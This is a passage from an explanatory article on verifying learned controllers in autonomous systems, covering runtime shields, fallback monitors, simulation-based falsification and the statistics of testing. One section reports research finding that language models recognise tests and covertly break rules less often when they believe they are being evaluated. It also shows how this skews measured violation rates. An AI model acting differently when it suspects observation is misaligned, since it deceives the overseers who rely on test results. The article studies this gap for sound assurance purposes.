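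The shield can give the learning system a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the system's choice and replace it if it is not permitted. The second arrangement also works for a finished network whose designers never planned for a shield. During training, the learner may receive a penalty for each action the shield replaces, but nothing guarantees that it will stop choosing such actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

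Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations of a robot on a grid, a car driving around a block, a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest, and the water tank. The shields for the grid, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The only input to the car's shield was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not affect its score. These were small worlds with simple rules, so the results are better evidence that shields need not slow learning than that they would work on a city street.

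A shield can run only in the situations that need it. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes using a network verifier before deployment to identify the input regions where the shield should operate.

The main drawback of shielding is that it needs a model. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply at least an approximate account of which actions are dangerous and when. If the tank does something the model rules out, their game counts it as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer applies. For example, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres if a faulty inlet delivered 3 litres per second, which could add 9 litres in three seconds and make the tank overflow.

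Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents follow the same design. An agent that can make payments or change a database can do harm directly, without anyone acting on its advice. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, treats each step as a proposal that takes effect only after a checker has tested it against stated conditions. For a payment, these might be a spending limit and a list of approved recipients. The proof assistant Lean has checked the underlying theory, but the proposed network of communicating checkers does not exist yet. Gopinath points out that a certificate covers only the properties people wrote into the specification, and that these should include what the system must remain able to do.

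### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. When a monitor finds that continuing would be unsafe, a simpler verified controller takes over. Similarly, on the F-15 with learning flight controls, conventional control replaced the neural networks if their commands changed too much too quickly.

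The fallback controller doesn't have to be good at the task. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give emergency braking and a safe hover as examples. They describe the design as separating capability from authority: the learned controller supplies the capability, but its authority to act depends on conditions that the monitor checks.

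The hard part is deciding when to switch. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration b, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/2b = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The fallback must therefore take over before the gap falls below 50 metres. If the monitor measures the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between measurements, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres.

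On ice, the same car may brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It needs 110 metres to stop, 10 during the reaction time and 100 while braking. If the fallback takes over at 50 metres, 40 metres remain after the reaction time, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second. The crash happens because the monitor's model assumes a dry road, even though the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as designed.

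Engineers could set the threshold at 110 metres in all weather. On a dry road, the fallback would brake at more than twice the necessary distance, and in dense traffic the learned controller would rarely be in use. Engineers could instead estimate the road's grip and adjust the threshold, but the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

### Carrying a proof over to the running system

A monitor can, to some extent, check the model it relies on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a safety proof about a model of the controller and its physical surroundings. A theorem prover then derives conditions to check at run time and proves them correct. The chosen action must be one the verified model permits, and the motion that follows must match the model's equations. If both conditions hold, the safety proof applies to what the system has just done; otherwise, a fallback takes over.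 According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), checking the whole model is one of the main differences from ordinary Simplex monitors, which deal only with the safety of the controls.

In the braking example, the model predicts that 0.1 seconds of braking will slow the car from 20 to 19.5 metres per second. On ice, it slows only to 19.8, so a ModelPlex monitor can detect that the model is wrong. But by then the car is already braking, and it needs about 98 metres to stop and has only about 38. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that they can guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. If engineers know that braking never falls below 2 metres per second squared, for example, they can use that figure to set the switching distance.

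Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proof to the executable program and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proof still assumes that the physical surroundings match the model, and the monitors check this while the robot runs.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) applied these tools to a simulated car that had to follow a planned path and reach each point on it within the speed limit. The researchers tested several automatic controllers and amateur human drivers on three tracks, with a tolerance of 1 metre. No run violated the safety requirement. The controllers' choices rarely failed their check. The car's motion failed more often, because the model used simpler physics than the simulator, and each failure triggered braking before normal control resumed. One controller, which always steered hard left or hard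 right, could not complete the track with long, fast curves. The formal guarantee assumes perfect sensing, and braking after a failed motion check is guaranteed to be safe only under further assumptions.

### Learning inside a verified set of actions

ModelPlex monitors can also restrict a system that is still learning. Fulton and Platzer (2018) call their version justified speculative control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. While the observed motion matches the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers. When it stops matching, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified ones. They prove that the system stays safe throughout training if the model is accurate.

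They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a score for each action by trial and error. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In one version of the test, the simulation matched the model. In the other, it moved the cars two units closer together at random, with a probability of 5%:

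| Simulation | Training method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitor prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly all of them when the model was slightly wrong. But the car lost the one in front from about 96% of the starting states, because the safety requirement doesn't include keeping up. Ordinary Q-learning performed so badly here that it is a weak baseline.

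Larger disturbances caused more crashes, with 18 when the probability was 25% and 41 when it was 50%. Fulton and Platzer then rewarded the learner for returning to states that the model describes, which reduced the crashes to 16 and 34. They did not compare free choice with a cautious fallback such as braking. Braking seems the better default for a car whose model has just failed, unless another vehicle is close behind.

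### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Some safety proofs rely on a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and where B equals zero, the system's motion must not reduce it. The system can then never reach an unsafe state. Engineers now often train a neural network to serve as B, and a verifier has to confirm that the network meets these conditions.

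Proving that a neural certificate is valid for every state can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) used certificates for a satellite approaching another. An existing verifier took 50 seconds to prove a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours.

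A single flight passes through very few of these states. The satellite's state consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A grid with 100 values for each has 10¹² points, but a path through it might need only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate only where the satellite could soon be:

1. From the current state and the limits on the satellite's thrust, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set time.
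2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the flight continues.
3. If it does, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where B equals zero. It then checks the conditions on B around that point, as far as the reachable region extends.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe.

The monitor needs the thrust limits but not access to the controller. Its predictions must extend two control steps beyond the time the fail-safe takes to work, because each check takes up to one step and its result must stay valid until the next result arrives.

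In 323 simulated flights from random starting points, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, compared with the 100 milliseconds between the satellite's control decisions. One 16-layer certificate had already failed the full verification. The monitor found a fault in it on 5 flights when checking 4 seconds ahead and on 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate may thus be valid in every state that a particular flight reaches. Checking further ahead finds more faults but also covers more states that the satellite would never have entered, so some of the extra warnings are probably unnecessary.

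The average check time is encouraging, but the guarantee holds only if every check finishes within one step. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the boundary where B equals zero, and that a fail-safe may then react too late.

### What a monitor cannot detect or prevent

A monitor can never report a violation of a liveness property, such as the requirement that a satellite eventually intends to return to its path, because no finite run can disprove it. Engineers can replace "eventually" with "within 60 seconds", which a monitor can check, but they must then justify that limit. Even for a safety property, a monitor can report only that no violation has happened so far. Zheng and colleagues add that some verified properties depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures, or take too long to evaluate during operation.

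A monitor is also limited by its inputs. In the Tempe crash, a braking monitor that relied on the software's predictions would have missed the danger for as long as the software did. An added distance margin can cover a known measurement error, but not an obstacle that never appears in the data. If the measured gap can be up to 3 metres too large, the fallback in the earlier example should take over at 53 metres instead of 50. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

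Neural networks raise the same problem, because a system in service cannot measure its own accuracy. Monitors have to use indirect signs of error, which *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) calls surrogates. One sign is that an image differs greatly from the training images. A network can still misread an ordinary image or classify a strange one correctly, so these monitors miss some errors and raise false alarms. The paper stresses that the monitors themselves need testing, and that developers should keep operating records to find missed failures.

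Sometimes no safe action is left. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at almost 19 metres per second. Formal guarantees exclude such cases. A shield's guarantee requires the system to start in a state from which it can stay safe, and Fulton and Platzer left out starting states where even full braking would end in a crash. The car can only avoid such situations by acting earlier, for example by driving more slowly past parked cars. The shield or monitor can enforce this only if its model includes pedestrians who appear suddenly.

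### Why design-time evidence is still necessary

Zheng and colleagues argue that run-time assurance completes rather than replaces design-time evidence. Engineers cannot anticipate everything a system will meet in service, so some risk remains after any amount of proof and testing. But run-time devices depend on design-time work. Verification identifies the conditions the monitor should enforce and shows that the fallback is safe. Testing reveals where the learned controller tends to fail and helps engineers set thresholds. The system's design determines what the monitor can observe.

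They also insist that a threshold based on tests is not a formal guarantee. If a car always braked at 4 metres per second squared or more in 10,000 tests on wet roads, engineers might set the switching distance for wet roads at 10 + 50 = 60 metres. That would be reasonable, but a worn tyre or a patch of oil could still make that distance too short.

The article sets out a research agenda and reports no trial of the complete scheme, but the examples above support its main argument. Each of these devices relies on a model or proof prepared in advance, but reduces what engineers have to prove about the learned controller. The water tank's shield works with any controller, so its guarantee still holds after the controller is retrained, whereas retraining would invalidate a proof about the network's weights.

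The learned controller still has to be good enough that the shield or fallback rarely intervenes. A car that brakes hard every few minutes may meet its safety specification, but few people would want to ride in it, and sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. The frequency of interventions depends on the learned controller and the roads where the car drives, so engineers have to measure it in simulation and on real vehicles.

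## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run an autonomous system's complete software through thousands of situations without endangering anyone. Engineers judge the system only by its behavior, so they need neither a proof about the software nor access to its weights. They test the whole system because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, information can change or disappear at each step from sensing to action, so a component's strong benchmark results do not show that the system works. The main method is falsification, an automated search for a case in which the system violates its specification. It needs a description of the situations to search, a score for each run and a way to choose the next run.

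### Describing a family of situations

Engineers describe driving scenarios at four levels of detail, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces to the PEGASUS project. A functional scenario is a sentence such as "a car cuts in on the motorway". An abstract scenario states the same relations formally, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario sets an exact value for each so that a simulator can run it.

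Searches usually start from ranges. *Scenic* (2020) presents a language for writing them, which the ScenicProver tool also uses. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the vehicles and people in them. For example, the line

`param OTHER_SPEED = VerifaiRange(7, 10)`

lets another car's speed take any value from 7 to 10 metres per second. Further lines can place that car on a road leading into a junction and exclude scenes that the engineers do not want. A program of about 30 lines can thus stand for an unlimited number of concrete scenarios.

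Somebody still has to decide which programs to write. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a generator that can produce over a million combinations of road users, manoeuvres and positions, with up to three other road users around the tested car. From a smaller set of 3,232 combinations, they chose 100 so that every omitted one differs from a chosen one in at most two attributes. They took another 27 scenarios from Californian collision reports. A language model translated each into Scenic in about 30 seconds, and a person usually made minor corrections. The generator offers only cars and pedestrians, so a cyclist can appear only if a collision report mentioned one.

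### Scoring how close a run came to failure

Pass-or-fail results give a search little guidance, because nearly all runs pass and look equally good. Falsification tools therefore calculate a margin, also called robustness, which measures how close a run came to failing. Suppose the gap to the car in front must stay above 5 metres. If the smallest gap during a run was 7 metres, the margin is 7 − 5 = +2. A run with a smallest gap of 5.5 metres has a margin of +0.5, so the search should try similar runs. A smallest gap of 4 metres gives a margin of −1, and a negative margin means the run failed.

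Signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities, extends this to longer requirements:

- For "always", the margin is the smallest value during the period.
- For "eventually", it is the largest.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins.
- For "not A", it is the margin of A with the sign reversed.

The rule for "and" works badly when the units differ. If a run keeps a gap 2 metres above its minimum and an engine speed 500 revolutions per minute below its maximum, the combined margin is 2, and the search may miss violations of the engine-speed limit even though they are more likely. Engineers can rescale the quantities, and some tools choose automatically which parts of the formula to measure.

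Scoring a simulation by distance also rates a light bump the same as a fatal crash, because the gap is zero in both. Chang and colleagues score collisions by the kinetic energy lost in the impact, so faster ones count more.

Requirements can also conflict. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a driverless car has to swerve out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who falls in front of it. They therefore rank the requirements and give each a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of requirements with lower priority. With four requirements in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the most important one counts for more than violating the other three together. Their ranking matched people's choices between pairs of recorded or simulated paths in about 81% of cases, while individual people agreed with the majority in about 84%.

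### Choosing the next run

With a scenario and a score, the search becomes a loop:

1. An optimiser picks a value for every open parameter.
2. The simulator runs the scenario with the tested software in control of its vehicle.
3. A monitor calculates the margin.
4. The optimiser uses this margin and earlier ones to pick the next values.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The optimiser chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds, and the margin is 120 minus the highest speed in those first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6, a margin of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which is a failure.

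A driver would guess this answer at once, but random sampling missed it in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Random choices almost never combine several near-maximum throttle settings with almost no braking. A tool called FReaK needed about five simulations on average. It learns a simplified model of the car from earlier runs and uses that model to calculate promising inputs.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser. Its prompt contained the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent runs, including when each came closest to failure. The model found a failing input with its first simulation in all ten attempts, presumably because it could infer what to try from the words "throttle" and "speed". An optimiser that receives only numbers has no such information before the first run.

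The language model matched or beat every competing tool on 14 of 21 requirements. On each of four others, it found no failure in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations, while FReaK found one every time. On a requirement for a neural-network controller, the language model found a failure in only one of ten attempts, while random sampling found one in all ten, after about 39 simulations on average. Engineers who rely on one search method can therefore miss failures that another would find quickly.

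Chang and colleagues ran the loop on two driving programs. One follows a planned path according to fixed rules, and the other is a neural network trained by reward. Their severity score adds up the weights of the broken rules, from 0 if the car broke none to 1 if it broke all of them:

| Scenarios | Driving program | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | fixed rules | 76.6% | 0.127 |
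| Common, vehicles only | trained network | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | fixed rules | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | trained network | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | fixed rules | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | trained network | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | fixed rules | 98.0% | 0.265 |
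| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | trained network | 92.7% | 0.105 |

In the near-accident scenarios, the two programs have nearly the same share of runs with a violation, but their severity scores differ. Neither column measures how often the programs would break a rule on the road, because the search deliberately looked for failures.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

*TeraSim* (2025) points out that predefined scenarios give unreliable crash rates because they do not occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. When a simulation does reproduce natural traffic, nearly every mile is uneventful. Importance sampling avoids both problems by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimated crash rate for the change.

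Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 trips, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, and a million ordinary simulations would produce about ten crashes. Now let the simulator include a cut-in in half of all trips. Each run x receives a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability of the run in natural traffic and q its probability in the altered simulation. A trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 have a cut-in and about 50 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the crashes divided by the number of trips, or 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one in 100,000.

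The method works well only if the engineers correctly guess which events are dangerous. Suppose the tested car also has a software fault that causes a crash in one of every 100,000 trips without a cut-in, so the true crash rate is about two in 100,000. The 500 simulated trips without a cut-in will probably not reveal the fault, in which case the estimate will be half the true rate. If one such crash appears, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but any single one can be badly wrong.

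A dangerous event in traffic depends on a sequence of choices by several drivers, and engineers can't list all such sequences. In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, a University of Michigan group used reinforcement learning to train virtual cars to perform manoeuvres that would challenge the car under test. Most moments of driving are uneventful, so the group removed those from the training data and kept critical ones, such as another driver running a red light. They called the method dense reinforcement learning. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), it reduced the test miles required by 99.99%. The group tested real cars on two Michigan test tracks, with virtual traffic around them.

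The group has since turned this approach into a proposed test for independent assessors, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each moment, for every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make, the software multiplies how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash with the tested car. It then alters the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total across its possible manoeuvres and lets the others drive naturally. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios p/q for all its steps.

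In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated car drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, and a lap ended early if the car crashed. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may be much safer.

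The runs also revealed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the Autoware car had a green light but stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle approaching a red light on the crossing road, because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights. The Autoware car also crashed repeatedly with cars that pushed into a roundabout without giving way, because it reacted only once they had entered its path.

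The researchers had given the software the true positions of all other road users, so its decisions caused all of these crashes, not faulty perception. This supports checking the decision-making as well as the sensors. A model checker could have found the traffic-light fault only if its specification had forbidden the car to stop in a junction for traffic facing a red light.

### When a search finds nothing

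If a search finds no failures, the conclusion engineers can draw depends on how they chose the runs. Suppose they draw 1,000 runs at random from a fixed distribution and none fails. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. This bound applies only to the software version and simulator they used, and to the mix of situations in the distribution, so it does not cover fog if the distribution contains none.

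This calculation is not valid for a guided search, because an optimiser does not draw its runs at random. If the search finds no failure, that result applies only to the method and budget used. It is stronger evidence if the same method has found faults that engineers planted in similar software, but it still does not provide a failure rate. In the example of the car that must not exceed 120, up to 15,000 random simulations found no violation, although holding the throttle down is enough to cause one.

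Liu and colleagues propose an assessment that includes a set of basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They assume that a car that passes one case would very probably pass similar ones, and they choose more cases where the danger is greater. From this they calculate a confidence level for the whole skill. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. It hit nobody in the tests with pedestrians at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

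The assumption about neighbouring cases is plausible for a car that brakes smoothly, but it does not always hold for software faults. The roundabout fault appeared only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, and tests on either side of that position would have passed. Random simulation also missed some of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found by searching backwards.

A failure found in simulation is stronger evidence than a search that finds none, because a single counterexample disproves the claim that the simulated system always meets its specification. The real system may not have the same fault if the simulator is inaccurate.

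### Replaying simulated cases on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such predictions directly. They wrote a Scenic program for a scenario in which a driverless car meets a pedestrian who steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the margin was the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 metres. They simulated 1,294 cases, selected some that the simulator predicted would fail and some that it predicted would be safe, and repeated them with a real car on a test track:

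| Prediction from the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The car was unsafe in 63% of the runs with a predicted failure and in 7% of those with a predicted safe result. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing cases worth the expense of a track test. But there were few runs. Even if all of them were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91% for the share of predicted failures that happen on the track, and about 68% to nearly 100% for the share of predicted safe runs that prove safe.

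A track test repeats the settings of a simulated case, but it cannot reproduce the run exactly. The dummy pedestrian may start slightly early or late, the real sensors have different delays and errors from the simulated ones, and the real brakes respond differently. These differences matter when the margin is small. A car travelling at 5 metres per second that starts to brake 0.1 seconds later stops half a metre further on, which turns a margin of +0.3 metres into −0.2.

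Searching for failures with an optimiser probably produces more false predictions than random sampling would, because the optimiser looks for the lowest margins in the simulator. A margin can be low because the driving software is at fault or because the simulator makes the situation harder than it really is, and the optimiser selects both kinds of case.

The single unsafe run among those predicted to be safe matters more for safety, because engineers rarely repeat safe-looking cases on a track. If 7% of 1,000 such cases were unsafe in reality, nobody would have planned to examine those 70 dangerous cases. The true share could be much higher or lower, since the estimate is based on only one unsafe run.

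Recorded data are a cheaper way to check software that interprets images. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes using a Scenic program to search a collection of labelled real pictures for matching scenes. If a network misses cars in simulated scenes but detects them in the matching real ones, the simulated images are the likely cause. The method requires real pictures of the scene, which are hardest to find for the most dangerous scenes. It also tests only how the network interprets images, because a recorded picture does not change when the car brakes.

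Liu and colleagues attribute the simulation gap mainly to sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people. Their Autoware test bypassed perception, so its crash rate describes a car that is always given everyone's position, and the rate for the complete system could be higher. To check the simulated behaviour, they compared their simulated human drivers with Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

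That agreement is partly built in. The simulator produces crashes by making drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the types of crash matched the records. The close match shows that the adjustment succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of how people would react to an autonomous car that stops unexpectedly in a junction, because the records mostly describe people driving among other people.

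### Simulators learned from recordings

Conventional simulators draw their images from three-dimensional models and calculate motion with equations that programmers wrote. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate the next images from recent video and an action, such as steering left. The tested software responds with another action, and the cycle repeats. Such a simulator can provide realistic images for software that turns camera images directly into steering commands and therefore cannot be tested with a list of positions.

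Liu and colleagues suggest sensor simulators such as NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos for this purpose. They think world models could also reproduce human driving, but say that accuracy over long periods remains a significant challenge. Errors can build up because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. If a world model had a 1% chance per second of a serious mistake, such as a car that vanishes behind a lorry and never reappears, about 45% of one-minute runs would contain at least one.

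Developers often measure the fidelity of generated video with the Fréchet video distance. Another neural network converts each real and each generated clip into a list of numbers that describe its content. The measure compares the averages and the spread of those numbers in the two collections. For a single number, with averages m and standard deviations s, it is

(m_real − m_generated)² + (s_real − s_generated)²

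A low value means that the two collections look alike overall, but it is weak evidence about any individual clip. If a pedestrian disappears for half a second in one clip out of 1,000, the averages barely change, even though that half second may determine whether the car brakes.

A more relevant measure for safety is whether the driving software behaves the same way in the world model as on the road. Engineers can regenerate a recorded drive with the world model and check whether the software brakes at the same moments and keeps the same distances. They can also repeat generated cases on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did with a conventional simulator. Good agreement on ordinary drives may not carry over to crashes, which are rare in the recordings that world models are trained on. A falsification search mostly tests these unusual situations, so it may report many failures that exist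 only in the world model.

### Language models that recognise a test

Language-model agents pose a difficulty that a braking controller does not, because their training data describe tests of language models and they can behave differently when a situation looks like one. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

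In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They used models that sometimes broke rules covertly, and found that the models did so less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Extra training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the fall.

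A simple formula shows how this affects the step from testing to deployment. Let r be the share of tests that an agent recognises, a its violation rate in those, and b its violation rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test then measures

r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never breaks a rule in them, so a = 0. If the measured violation rate is 1%, then b = 1% / 0.2 = 5%. In real use, where the agent rarely suspects a test, its violation rate would be close to 5%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero whatever b was. More tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

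An agent that commands drones may recognize a simulator by its perfectly regular position reports, repeated scenery or a tool with "sim" in its name. Engineers can remove the clues they know about, or replay the messages and sensor reports from a real mission. A replay stays realistic only until the agent does something the original operator did not. A simulator then has to generate the consequences, and the clues may return.

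## Testing the complete system on tracks and in service

A test of the complete system runs the decision-maker with the real sensors, computers, motors and brakes, among real objects or people. It can reveal problems that nobody put into a model, such as a lens that fogs on cold mornings, a connector that works loose, or a driver who waves the car through out of turn. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris that researchers checked against 20 requirements. On a physical testbed, the hardware's limits exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

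Timing can cause such a gap. Braking software that responds quickly on a desktop computer may be much slower on the car's own computer when the cameras send a lot of data. A simulator that pauses the traffic until the software responds would never show the delay.

### From the bench to the road

Engineers usually add real parts in stages, so that they can find and fix most faults cheaply before anyone is at risk. They first connect the vehicle's actual computer to a simulator, which supplies artificial sensor signals and receives the computer's commands. This step, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, exposes delays and overloaded processors. They then test the vehicle on a closed track, then on public roads with a human supervisor who can take over, and finally in service without one.

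Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software at a University of Michigan track. A dummy car and a dummy child moved on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. The Tesla had to rely on its own sensors, and the testers attached only a GPS unit to time the platforms' movements. The car passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

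They also installed Autoware, the open-source system they had tested in simulation, in a real Lincoln. The Lincoln drove on the track while its computer received the positions of simulated traffic. It crashed into virtual cars in several ways, much as Autoware had in simulation. In one case, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. This arrangement tests real steering and brakes without endangering other drivers, but it leaves out perception, as the simulation did.

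Supervised driving on public roads tests the car in real traffic, but the supervisor makes the results harder to interpret. When a supervisor brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have braked a moment later. The supervisor may also fail to act, as in the Tempe crash. Service without a supervisor shows how the car responds on its own, but no supervisor can then step in to limit the harm from its mistakes.

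### A helicopter that met its requirements

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu examined tests of a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing sites. They applied the US military's two kinds of test. Developmental tests check a system against its contract requirements, and operational tests check whether it can do its job in realistic conditions.

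The helicopter's decision-making system, TALOS, scanned the ground with a laser. It had to find a landing area with a slope of less than 3 degrees and no obstacle as large as an 18-inch equipment case. A pilot stayed on board to take over if necessary. In six developmental flights in Virginia, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings and met every requirement. When a tester drove a golf cart into the landing area, the helicopter broke off its approach and flew an escape route.

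The operational flights took place in the Californian desert, where the helicopter delivered supplies to Marines on exercise. It made 46 more autonomous landings, including one in dust thick enough to hide the ground from the pilot. TALOS treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including shrubs and tumbleweed, so it rejected sites that a pilot would have accepted, knowing that the rotor downwash would blow the tumbleweed away. On one flight, the Marines marked the landing spot with sandbags, as they would for a pilot. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, and the pilot had to take over. On another, the pilot landed manually to deliver water because TALOS could not find an acceptable site among the bushes.

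Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who decide when pilots are fully qualified. The officers all agreed that TALOS did not show the judgement they require. None of its choices would have been unsafe, but it could not be relied on to complete the mission. The main problem was the specification, because TALOS did what its contract required.

The verdict is a little harsh on a technology demonstrator with deliberately large safety margins. Engineers could add rules for sandbags and tumbleweed, but they would know to do so only because of the desert flights, and the next location might have obstacles that neither they nor the Marines had thought of.

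### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

The 79 landings contained no unsafe choice, but they support only a weak claim about safety. The calculation that gave a limit of 0.3% for 1,000 simulated runs without a failure works for any number of trials n and any failure rate p. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free trials that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

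Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p). Since ln 20 is about 3 and −ln(1 − p) is approximately p when p is small, about 3/p failure-free trials are needed. Conversely, n trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/n. For the helicopter, this bound is 3/79, or 3.8%, so it could still make an unsafe choice in one of every 26 landings.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, it must drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Other targets need very different amounts of testing:

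| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing without a failure | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 landings | 300 landings | 30 days at 10 a day |
| Fewer deaths per mile than on US roads in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340 years for 1,000 systems running continuously |

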